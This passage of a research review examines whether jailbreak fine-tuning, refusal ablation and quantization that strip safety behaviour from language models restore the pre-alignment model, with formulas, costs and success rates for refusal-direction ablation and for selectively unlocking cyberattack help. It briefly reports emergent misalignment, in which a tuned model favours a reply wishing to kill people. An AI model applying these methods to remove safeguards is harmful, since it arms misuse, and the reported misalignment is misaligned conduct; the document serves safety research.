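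- Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, also changed only a few layers. On a ten-point scale where the original model scored 5.8, the remaining memorisation rose from 1.2 at full precision to 2.0 at 8 bits and 2.4 at 4 bits. Some knowledge therefore returned even at 8 bits.
- Mishra and Mehreen added a penalty for outputs that stayed too close to the original model's. Only one of their ten settings reduced verbatim recall at 4 bits, and only from 24.4 to 24.2.

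### Does rounding undo refusal training?

The experiments above all concern unlearning, which is a poor guide to refusal training if the two change the weights by different amounts. Zhang and colleagues note that unlearning typically uses much lower learning rates than ordinary training. But the weight changes in the Mistral experiments were also very small, so their size alone doesn't rule out a similar effect on refusals.

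Some audits have found that compression makes models less safe. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites one by Kharinaev and colleagues as evidence that compression can "silently erase safety guardrails". But such audits count harmful answers, and rounding can make a model give more of them by damaging it, without returning it to its earlier state.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. In one experiment, Kaya forced the first few words of a compliant answer and checked whether the model continued with harmful content. After quantization, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% for Qwen2.5-3B, while the other two models showed no significant change.

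In the other test, the models received jailbreak prompts and chose their own opening words. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often, at 34.8% compared with 45.0% before rounding, and refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test. If 4-bit rounding generally cancelled refusal training, compliance should have risen for every model in both tests.

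Kaya also replaced the real rounding error with artificial errors of the same size. Random errors shifted the two affected models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error appeared to reverse each model's shift, although neither reversed result was statistically significant on its own. The original shifts seem to come from the particular pattern of rounding. The results are also evidence that refusal in these two models does not depend on a region of weights so narrow that any error of that size would destroy it.

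Kaya compared each compressed model with its own uncompressed version, not with the base model, so the extra compliance in Qwen2.5-3B could be a partial return to an earlier state or damage from compression. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compress the aligned and pre-alignment checkpoints with the same steps, count the weights that round to the same value in both, and compare the outputs of the two compressed models.

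This route probably won't work for gpt-oss. OpenAI did the post-training with more than 90% of the weights already rounded to about 4 bits each, so the models learned to refuse with rounded weights. Rounding them to the same format again would change nothing.

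## How is harmful compliance restored without restoring the weights?

An attacker who only wants answers to harmful requests can make the aligned checkpoint comply by jailbreak fine-tuning, which trains it further, or by refusal ablation, which edits its weights directly. Neither method uses the pre-alignment checkpoint or any information about it.

### Training the model to comply

Jailbreak fine-tuning works like ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the sample answers comply with harmful requests. For a request x and a sample answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

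L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gives each token, given the request and the answer so far. The loss falls as the compliant answer becomes more likely. No term in it rewards closeness to the pre-alignment checkpoint, in weights or in outputs.

The attack needs little data because the model already learned most of what goes into a harmful answer during pretraining. The model only has to stop refusing, and whether it refuses depends largely on its first few words. Suppose an aligned model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 1%. That token adds 4.6 to the loss. The same model might give each later token a probability of 90%, which adds only 0.1. Fine-tuning therefore corrects the opening far more strongly per token than the rest of the answer.

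*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) cites an argument by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that safety alignment is "shallow", meaning that most of its effect is in the first few tokens of the output. An early experiment on Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open-weight chat models of 2023, fits this account. The unmodified models refused almost every request in a set of 520 harmful instructions. With the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) left out and the first words of a compliant answer added to the end of each prompt, the models refused only 35–55% of the time.

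The same researchers then removed most of the remaining refusals by training, as described in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023). They spent less than $200 and used one graphics card. Their version of the largest model, with 70 billion weights, refused 5 of the 520 instructions. On a second set of 783 harmful questions, the altered model refused 5, compared with 744 for the original. It also answered nearly all of 103 requests about copyright, a topic missing from its training examples, so it had learned to comply in general. Its scores on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense each rose by about one point.

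In LoRA fine-tuning, the correction BA starts at zero, so the attack begins exactly at the aligned checkpoint. It would restore the base model's weights only if BA happened to cancel every change Meta had made since pretraining, and the loss does not push BA towards that.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that developers could degrade a model's safety this way by accident. Harmless examples usually contain helpful answers and few or no refusals, so training rewards the model for answering and does not penalise it for ceasing to refuse. Refusal may also be easy to disturb because it depends on few weights. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites an estimate that only about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety, although newer models may spread safety more widely.

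### Fine-tuning a closed model

In the same 2023 study, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and a very small dataset to train a closed model to comply with harmful requests. Just over a year later, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. It also included an open-weight model from DeepSeek with 70 billion weights.

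An automatic judge scored how specific and convincing each harmful answer was. Before the attack, the four models refused nearly every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. No topic was refused every time. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, the models answered even the most often refused test request seven times.

These closed models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how well current fine-tuning services resist attack. Murphy and colleagues thought that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the closed models. A developer can add such a filter because the altered model still runs on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, the attacker controls the software and can leave the filter out.

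### Deleting the refusal direction

Refusal ablation requires access to the weights, but no training and no examples of harmful answers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in a study of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. The method acts on the residual stream, the main channel between a transformer's layers. For each token, this channel carries a vector of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector.

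Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the vectors for each group at the same layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (mean for harmful instructions) − (mean for harmless instructions)

Dividing d by its length gives a vector r of length one, the candidate refusal direction. Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate. The researchers tested the candidates and kept the one that best removed refusal when deleted and caused refusal when added, without changing much else. Adding it made Google's Gemma 7B decline to list the benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

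The product rᵀx is a single number that measures how far a vector x points along r. Subtracting r(rᵀx) from x removes that part and leaves the rest of the vector alone. An attacker can do this while the model runs, or make the change permanent by editing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − rrᵀW

For an invented example in two dimensions, let r be (0.6, 0.8) and let W be the matrix (5, 0; 0, 5). Then rᵀW is the row (3, 4), and multiplying r by that row gives (1.8, 2.4; 2.4, 3.2). Subtracting this from W leaves W′ = (3.2, −2.4; −2.4, 1.8). The output of W′ has no component along r for any input, because the two entries of rᵀW′, 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 and −0.6 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 1.8, are both zero.

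The matrix that refusal ablation subtracts from each weight matrix W it edits has rank one, because each of its rows is a multiple of the same row, rᵀW. In the example, the second row is 4/3 of the first. This is the lowest rank a change can have, though the edit is repeated in every layer. A matrix with 4,096 output dimensions loses one of them.

The edit deletes everything that W writes along r, including anything the base model already wrote there. It does not subtract what safety training added to W, and its formula does not contain the earlier weights.

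Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The attack succeeded on 78–84% of the requests for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen. For the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, it succeeded on 23% with Meta's default system prompt and 80% without it. The higher figure is more relevant to an open-weight release, because anyone with the weights can drop the system prompt. Editing a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5 in computing.

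### One direction, several or many modules?

The success of a single-direction edit suggests that refusal has a very simple structure, but later studies disagree about whether it does. If refusal depends on several separate mechanisms, a model should still refuse harmful requests after one of them is deleted.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, support the single-direction view for refusals that come from safety training. In the two small models they tested, one direction was enough to reliably both cause and suppress these refusals, and extra directions added little. But when they told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions did not fully control the resulting refusals.

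Even when one direction is enough to control refusal, other directions may control it too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by training them instead of subtracting averages. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all sums λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … where the b's are perpendicular directions and no λ is negative. They also found independent directions, meaning that deleting one does not change how strongly the model expresses another. Perpendicular directions are not always independent, because later layers can mix them.

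Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to assist with a crime to admitting that a question is incomplete. The directions differed clearly, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it worded its refusals.

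Deleting the directions gave a less uniform result. Joad and colleagues deleted each of the 11 directions separately in three models, and in 27 of the 33 cases this removed less than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed test set. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt removed 70–87%. Because this was also a single direction, the choice of prompts used to compute it may matter as much as the number of directions an attacker deletes.

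Refusal can also depend on many parts of the network. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) traces which components write along the refusal direction in four models. The largest single contributions come from attention, which moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward parts make smaller ones across many layers.

These findings can be reconciled, because many components can contribute to refusal and still send their signals through one direction. Deleting that direction would then block them all. Single-direction edits show that a given model has such a bottleneck, but they don't show that refusal begins in one place.

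Some models may have no bottleneck of this kind. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three directions in the smaller gpt-oss model. Deleting the first reversed 4% of refusals, and deleting the second reversed none. Deleting the third removed 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. These results rule out those three directions, but a better direction or another kind of edit could still work.

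### A test of 24 models

In July 2026, Hadetskyi and colleagues at the security company Cracken AI applied the same basic edit to 24 open models, ranging from 0.6 billion weights to about a trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K2. A model's size did not predict how far refusal fell. On average across topics, refusal fell by 23 percentage points in Kimi K2 but did not change in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion weights. It fell by 39 points in the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 but by only 1 point in the 14-billion version.

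The study's results also support the view that many layers contribute to refusal. Editing layers spread through the network reduced refusal by up to 70 points more than editing the layers with the strongest refusal signal. But the study edited at most 30% of each model's layers, so "resistant" here means only resistant to one limited edit. According to the paper, other tools can remove refusal from models that resisted this edit, including Mistral Large.

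The study names the method of safety training as the best predictor of the outcome. It reports reductions of only 5 to 8 points for models trained with one kind of reinforcement learning, but it also lists the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, which had a 39-point reduction, among those models. All the models in that group come from Alibaba, so the data can't separate the effect of the training method from that of Alibaba's other choices. The study also classifies another model, GLM-4.7, differently in its text and its table.

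The researchers wanted a model that would help with cyberattacks but keep its other refusals, so they computed the direction from pairs of offensive and educational security questions. On their own test set, Kimi K2's refusal of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while it still refused all requests for explicit content and 75% of those about violence. On prompts from public benchmarks, refusal of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. The edited models complied most readily with requests similar to those used to compute the direction, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

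This selective result shows that behaviour-level reversal can produce a combination of behaviours that the model did not have at any earlier stage, which recovering an old checkpoint cannot do. A base model that has never learned to refuse would not decline explicit content while helping with cyberattacks.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

Developers may have made refusal more robust since 2024, and the creator of a newer editing method claims that direction-based edits increasingly fail on recent models. Young tested this claim in November 2026 on five pairs of older and newer releases. In four pairs, each model had 22 to 32 billion weights. The models in the fifth pair had 7 billion and 4 billion.

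Young compared several direction-based edits with the newer method, arbitrary-rank ablation, which works without finding a direction. It optimises a correction to each chosen matrix so that the matrix's outputs for harmless prompts stay the same and its outputs for harmful prompts resemble them. The correction has rank 50, compared with at most 6 for the direction-based edits. An automatic search tuned every edit within the same number of trials, and an automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used.

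The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
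| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The change in remaining refusal ranged from −1 to +37 points for the direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 points for the optimised edit. Newer models were not harder to edit in general. The OLMo pair fits the claim best. Its two original models refused about equally often, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals after the direction-based edits and slightly fewer after the optimised edit. In the Qwen pair, the optimised edit weakened more on the newer model than the direction-based edits did.

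Most of these differences are uncertain, because Young ran each search only once for the four larger pairs. For the small pair, a second run with a different random seed changed the refusal rate in all ten combinations of model and method, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. It also reduced the optimised edit's difference from +14.2 points to zero. Young used this variation to estimate the uncertainty for the larger models in two ways. Among the changes in remaining refusal, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was distinguishable from run-to-run variation under both estimates.

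Other figures also depend on which prompts and edits were tested. The newer Gemma model kept an average of 4.7 points more refusal than the older one, but this increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public prompts, it kept 6.8 points less. Gemma-4-31B still refused 90% of the prompts after one direction-based edit but only 0.6% after the optimised edit, so an auditor who had tried only the first might have concluded that the model was robust.

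Differences in architecture can also be mistaken for stronger safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each number in a matrix's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of the deleted direction. For example, if the deleted direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), the output (4, −3) has no component along r, but halving its second number gives (4, −1.5), which does. Correcting one of the edits for this rescaling lowered refusal in all four models, by 20 points in Gemma-4-31B, but left most of the difference between the OLMo releases.

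The remaining refusal rates in this study are an upper limit on what a determined attacker would face, because edited versions that other people had already published refused less often in several cases. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average capability scores stayed within a point of the original models' scores.

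### What the edits cost

An edited model is useful to an attacker only if it keeps its abilities. Arditi and colleagues found that, in the largest model of each family they tested, scores on tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models learn to refuse.

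Choosing the direction more carefully reduces this loss. Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions so that deleting them would leave harmless answers unchanged. On Gemma 2 9B, deleting the difference of averages lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while deleting a trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, using the trained directions reduced the loss by about 40% on average.

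Mathematical performance can fall much more. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four editing tools and found changes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. Two of the tools changed the average score by less than 0.3 points, so a large loss is avoidable. In problems with several steps, a small error early in the calculation spoils the final answer. Hadetskyi and colleagues found a loss of at most 2.8 points across their 24 models, but they used only MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could miss this kind of damage.

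In the 2026 study, the 42 main edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points on average over five benchmarks. The correction for rescaled outputs did much more damage in two cases, lowering Gemma-4-31B's score by 21.4 points and OLMo-2-32B's by 8.1. Removing refusal also doesn't give a model skills it lacked. Young cites an experiment in which deleting one direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on security tasks only from 46% to 50%.

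### Two weak measures of success

Many studies and tools count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts helpful answers that include a warning as refusals. It also counts nonsense as compliance. A judge that scores the content of answers can also miss serious damage to the model. Murphy and colleagues produced one model that refused only 1.7% of requests and had a harmfulness score above 93%, but when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality of the answers had dropped sharply.

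Young compared phrase counts with an automatic judge on the same answers from the 42 edited models. When the count covered only the first 100 tokens, as it did during the search, the two methods agreed on average but differed by 7 points in either direction for a typical model. Over the full answers, the phrase count was 8.4 points higher, mainly because models added disclaimers late in answers that the judge classified as compliant. Nobody has checked this judge against human ratings of edited models, so the comparison can't establish which measure is right.

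The other common measure is the divergence between the edited and original models' probabilities for the first token of their answers to harmless prompts. It takes little computation, but two models can choose the same first token and then differ in the rest of the answer. In Young's data, first-token divergence had almost no correlation with the change in capability (−0.03), whereas divergence over whole answers had a moderate one (−0.48). The two largest capability losses occurred in models that met the study's limit on first-token divergence.

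Both kinds of divergence also use the aligned model as the reference. A low value shows that the edit changed the outputs little on harmless prompts, but not whether it brought them any closer to those of the pre-alignment checkpoint.

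## Does restoring the behaviour restore the earlier model?

Making an aligned model comply does not generally restore its earlier weights, and refusal ablation usually moves the weights further from them. It is less clear whether the model's outputs become closer to the earlier model's, because few studies have compared an attacked model with its base model.

### How much of the safety training does an attack undo?

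Suppose a model has only two weights, and the first sets how strongly it refuses. The base weights are (1, 2), and safety fine-tuning moves them to (1.5, 2.5). Refusal ablation sets the first weight to zero and leaves the second alone, giving (0, 2.5). The edited model refuses less than the base model because its first weight is 0 instead of 1.

The edited weights are also further from the base than the aligned weights were. The aligned weights differed from the base by 0.5 in each coordinate, a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The edited weights differ by 1 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, a distance of about 1.12.

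The reversal fraction measures how much of an earlier change a later change cancels. Let E be the change from safety training (aligned weights minus base weights) and U the change from the attack (attacked weights minus aligned weights). Then

reversal fraction = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of U and E and adding up the results, and ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E. A fraction of 0 means that the attack cancelled none of the safety training's change, 1 means all of it, and anything above 1 is overshoot. In the example, E is (0.5, 0.5) and U is (−1.5, 0), so ⟨U, E⟩ is −0.75, ‖E‖² is 0.5 and the reversal fraction is 1.5.

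Someone who saw only the 1.5 might conclude that the attack had gone all the way back to the base model and a little beyond. But the fraction counts only movement along the line between the base and aligned weights, and the edit also moved the weights sideways. If f is the reversal fraction and S is the sideways part of the attack's change, the squared distance from the base is

(1 − f)²‖E‖² + ‖S‖²

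In the example, the first term is 0.125 and the second is 1.125, so nearly all the remaining distance is sideways. A weaker edit that lowered the first weight only to 0.5 would have a reversal fraction of exactly 1 but still be 0.71 from the base, no closer than the aligned model. Researchers therefore need to report the distance as well as the fraction.

### Why deleting a direction overshoots

The same thing happens in a full-sized weight matrix. Let W₀ be the base matrix, Δ the change that safety training made to it, and r the refusal direction. Refusal ablation changes the matrix only along r, where it replaces rᵀ(W₀ + Δ) with zero. Along that direction, the gap from the base was rᵀΔ before the edit and has the size of rᵀW₀ afterwards. The squared distance from the base therefore changes by

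‖rᵀW₀‖² − ‖rᵀΔ‖²

In the two-weight example, this is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, which matches the rise from 0.5 to 1.25.

Ablation thus brings a matrix closer to the base only if safety training changed the weights' component along r by more than the size of that component in the base model. That is unlikely, because fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their size. In the Mistral experiments with Spectral DeTuning, supervised fine-tuning changed a typical weight by about 0.00004.

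Jailbreak fine-tuning has no such formula, since its result depends on the training examples. But the reversal fraction cannot exceed ‖U‖/‖E‖, the size of the attack's weight change divided by the size of safety training's. If an attack moves the weights a tenth as far as safety training did, it can undo at most a tenth of that training's change, even if the model stops refusing altogether. An attack that uses LoRA also cannot fully cancel a change of higher rank than its own update.

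No published study appears to report the reversal fraction of an attack on safety training, although anyone could calculate it for model families whose developers publish both base and aligned weights. The closest measurement comes from an experiment in the opposite direction.

### Refusal can return without the old weights

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) used ablation to remove refusal from five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then tested whether ordinary fine-tuning would bring it back. They trained one copy of each ablated model with SFT on general instructions and another with RLHF. They measured refusal on 100 harmful prompts.

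| Model | Original refusal rate | After ablation | After ablation and SFT | After ablation and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

SFT restored much of the models' refusal behaviour even though only about 0.1% of its examples (roughly 260) contained a refusal. The RLHF data had prompts but no sample refusals. The reward model gave harmful answers low scores, which provided a weaker training signal for refusing. The two methods also used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF is generally worse at restoring refusal.

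The ablation probably still had some effect on SOLAR after SFT. The edited copy's refusal rate reached only 62%, while the same SFT raised an unedited copy's rate from 60% to 79%. The edited copy appears to have recovered completely only if it is compared with the unedited copy before SFT.

Glass and colleagues calculated the reversal fraction, which is the share of the ablation edit that later fine-tuning cancelled. It averaged 0.27% across the five models that had ablation followed by SFT, and the highest value was 0.79%, for SOLAR. Refusal had largely returned even though the edit was still almost entirely in place.

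The paper's headline figure of at most 0.79% covers 20 runs, but ten of them used a different edit, which shortened answers. Another five used RLHF, after which refusal barely rose. Only the five runs with ablation and SFT show refusal returning while the edit remained.

The reversal fraction was low partly because SFT changed the weights so little. In the three Llama models, ablation had completely removed the refusal direction, and SFT put back less than 2% of the original strength along it, so the reversal fraction could not have exceeded 2% even if the new weights had matched the original pattern exactly. The new pattern also hardly resembled the original, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071 along the direction across the six runs on fully ablated Llama models.

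The models must therefore have relearned refusal mostly by other means. Glass and colleagues did not identify these means or test whether a second ablation along the same direction would remove the recovered refusal. They examined only the two types of matrix that contained the edit, and the reversal fraction measures only how much of the weight change was directly cancelled.

The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can largely revert without its weights reverting. It cannot show how much of the original safety training a jailbreak attack would undo, because ablation removes one direction from each matrix it edits, whereas safety training can spread small changes across many directions. An attack might cancel more or less of such a change than in this experiment.

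### An attempt to recover a base model's outputs

In August 2025, Jack Morris released a substitute for the smaller gpt-oss base model, which was an attempt at distribution-level reversal. According to VentureBeat, Morris first tried prompting the aligned model to produce base-like text, which did not work. Morris then reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small correction might make the model behave like a base model again.

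According to Morris's Hugging Face model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, training that correction adjusted about 60 million numbers, equal to 0.3% of the model's 21 billion parameters. Morris then merged the result into the weights. The correction affected only a few layers, so it left in place any changes that OpenAI's post-training had made to the others and cannot have restored the old weights.

The sample outputs look like a base model's. The model continued the question "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions instead of answering it. It also produced material the aligned model would refuse to give, including instructions for building a weapon, and reproduced three of the six book excerpts Morris tried.

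These examples show that the model can continue text freely, but not how closely its probabilities match those of OpenAI's real base model. Morris trained the model to predict FineWeb, a public collection of web text, but OpenAI may have pretrained on a very different mixture. So the model could get better at predicting FineWeb while moving away from the real base model's outputs. Morris tried to avoid this by keeping the correction small, so that the model would recover an old ability rather than learn new material.

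Some of the assistant's behaviour also remained. The model sometimes acted like a polite chatbot when a prompt resembled a conversation, though a real base model might do the same if its training data included such conversations. It could still do reasoning tasks in OpenAI's chat format, though somewhat less well. That is stronger evidence that some effects of post-training remained, since the model probably learned the format during post-training.

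The model card doesn't report how closely the extracted model matches the original base model, and outsiders can't check because the original is unpublished. But researchers could test the method on a model family with a published base model, by applying it to the aligned version and checking whether this moves its outputs closer to the base model's. VentureBeat reported that Morris planned to try the extraction on instruction-tuned models such as Qwen's, which would allow such a comparison.

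One possible test comes from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which measures how well models can produce answers at requested frequencies. The error is the total variation distance between the requested and actual frequencies, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The researchers added different amounts of the instruction-tuning change to the base weights:

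| Model family | Base weights | Full instruction-tuning change | 125% of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.236 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.198 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

If a reversed Qwen2.5 model scored close to 0.198, it would have regained this feature of the base model's outputs. It could still differ from the base model in other ways, so a convincing check would need many kinds of prompt.

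### Do attacked models drift back towards the base?

The clearest evidence of a partial return comes from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), which compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further training on code with security flaws. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that this kind of training also makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Giordani argues that the harmful behaviour reappears as earlier alignment wears away, rather than being new.

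In one test, the three models assigned probabilities to a reply in which the AI wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The instruction-tuned model gave the reply a much lower probability than the other two, whose token probabilities were very similar. Giordani reports the same pattern across datasets.

Giordani also compared the models' internal activations along a line defined by the average difference between the base and instruction-tuned models. In the early layers, the model trained on insecure code was close to the instruction-tuned model along this line, but in the deeper layers it moved towards the base model.

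Like the reversal fraction, this measurement ignores sideways movement, so a model could move halfway back along the line while also moving far from both of the other models. Giordani did not compare the weights, and the study covers one model family trained on insecure code, so its results may not apply to jailbreak fine-tuning.

Refusal ablation gave a different result in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), which compares four model families. For each family, the study took the base model, the aligned model and a publicly available ablated version, and found the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The table shows the angles between these directions, where 0° means identical and 90° means perpendicular.

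| Family | Base and aligned | Base and ablated | Aligned and ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 29° | 21° |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 20° | 11° |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 52° | 42° |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 74° | 26° |

In every family, the ablated model was further from the base model than the aligned model was, although the gap was only 1° for Gemma 3. The pattern matches the two-weight example, but it comes from angles between activations rather than from the weights themselves, and the models were small, with at most 1.3 billion weights.

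The direction in this study also differs from the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer measured an angle of about 73° between the two in the aligned models, using prompts in the chat format. Removing refusal barely affected how well the activations separated harmful from harmless prompts, and the base models' activations separated them about as well. The ability to recognise harmful requests therefore seems to come before safety training and survive ablation, so finding it in an attacked model is not evidence that the earlier model has returned.

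Ablation also changes some models internally more than others. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compared refusal directions before and after ablation. Their cosine similarity fell as low as 0.30 in one layer of a Llama model but stayed at 0.70 or above in a Gemma model.

Different attacks on the same model may produce models that differ from each other. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) started from aligned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and made them comply with harmful requests in three ways: supervised training on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and refusal ablation. It reports that the resulting models differed in both behaviour and internal mechanism. If all three attacked models behave differently, at most one of them can match the earlier model's outputs.

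### Is safety stored in a separate part of the weights?

If safety training changed a distinct part of the weights, an attacker might be able to reverse that part and leave the rest alone. Restoring the behaviour would then come close to restoring the weights from before the safety stage. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights.

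Researchers subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights and used SVD to find the directions in which alignment had changed each matrix most. They repeated the analysis on models they had safety-tuned themselves by training the base models only on safe answers. They then trained the aligned and safety-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and measured how much of each new weight change fell along these directions. The share was about the same for both kinds of training, so harmful training did not target these directions in particular.

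Ponkshe and colleagues then kept only the part of each new change that lay along the main alignment directions. They report that this part improved performance at mathematics more than an equally large part along random directions, and also made harmful training more effective. They conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

In some results, the main directions had little advantage over random ones. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B had a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random choices. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the score was 1.90, between the 1.92 and 1.83 for the random choices. The evidence that the main directions are especially powerful is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are not specific to safety.

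In another test, the researchers trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting change along the alignment directions. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered mathematics performance less.

Their most direct evidence on reversal comes from comparing the main directions of useful, harmful and safety training. The comparison ignores whether a change goes forwards or backwards, so an attack that exactly reversed safety training would get the highest possible overlap score. Yet the overlap between harmful and safety training was never the highest of the three pairs and was sometimes the lowest, so harmful training in these models did not simply reverse safety training.

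This doesn't conflict with the success of refusal ablation, since refusal can depend on a single direction even if the weight changes that produce it are mixed up with everything else the model learned. The study tested only linear subspaces, so it doesn't rule out a nonlinear way of separating those changes from the rest.

Other work suggests that some weights matter more to safety than others. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a method that restores a model's lost alignment by returning a selected subset of its weights to their aligned values. But restoring a subset of weights can be enough to bring back refusal even if the model also uses those weights for other purposes.

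*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) looked for a harmful component in fine-tuning on data that appears harmless. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless-looking datasets, one of which made it less safe. The resulting weight changes were similar overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 in the matrices examined, but the similarity was −0.06 among the 5% of weights where they differed most. Selecting the weights that differed most would lower the similarity in any case. A more informative result is that, in these weights, the safety-eroding change was closer than the ordinary one to two changes from openly harmful training, with similarities of 0.13 and 0.23, compared with 0.04 and 0.20. These differences are small, and the researchers did not test whether the same weights had changed during the original alignment.

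Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. They measured the loss, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability, before and after fine-tuning. Across six models, the correlation between the losses before and after was 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful examples and at most 0.55 on ordinary instructions.

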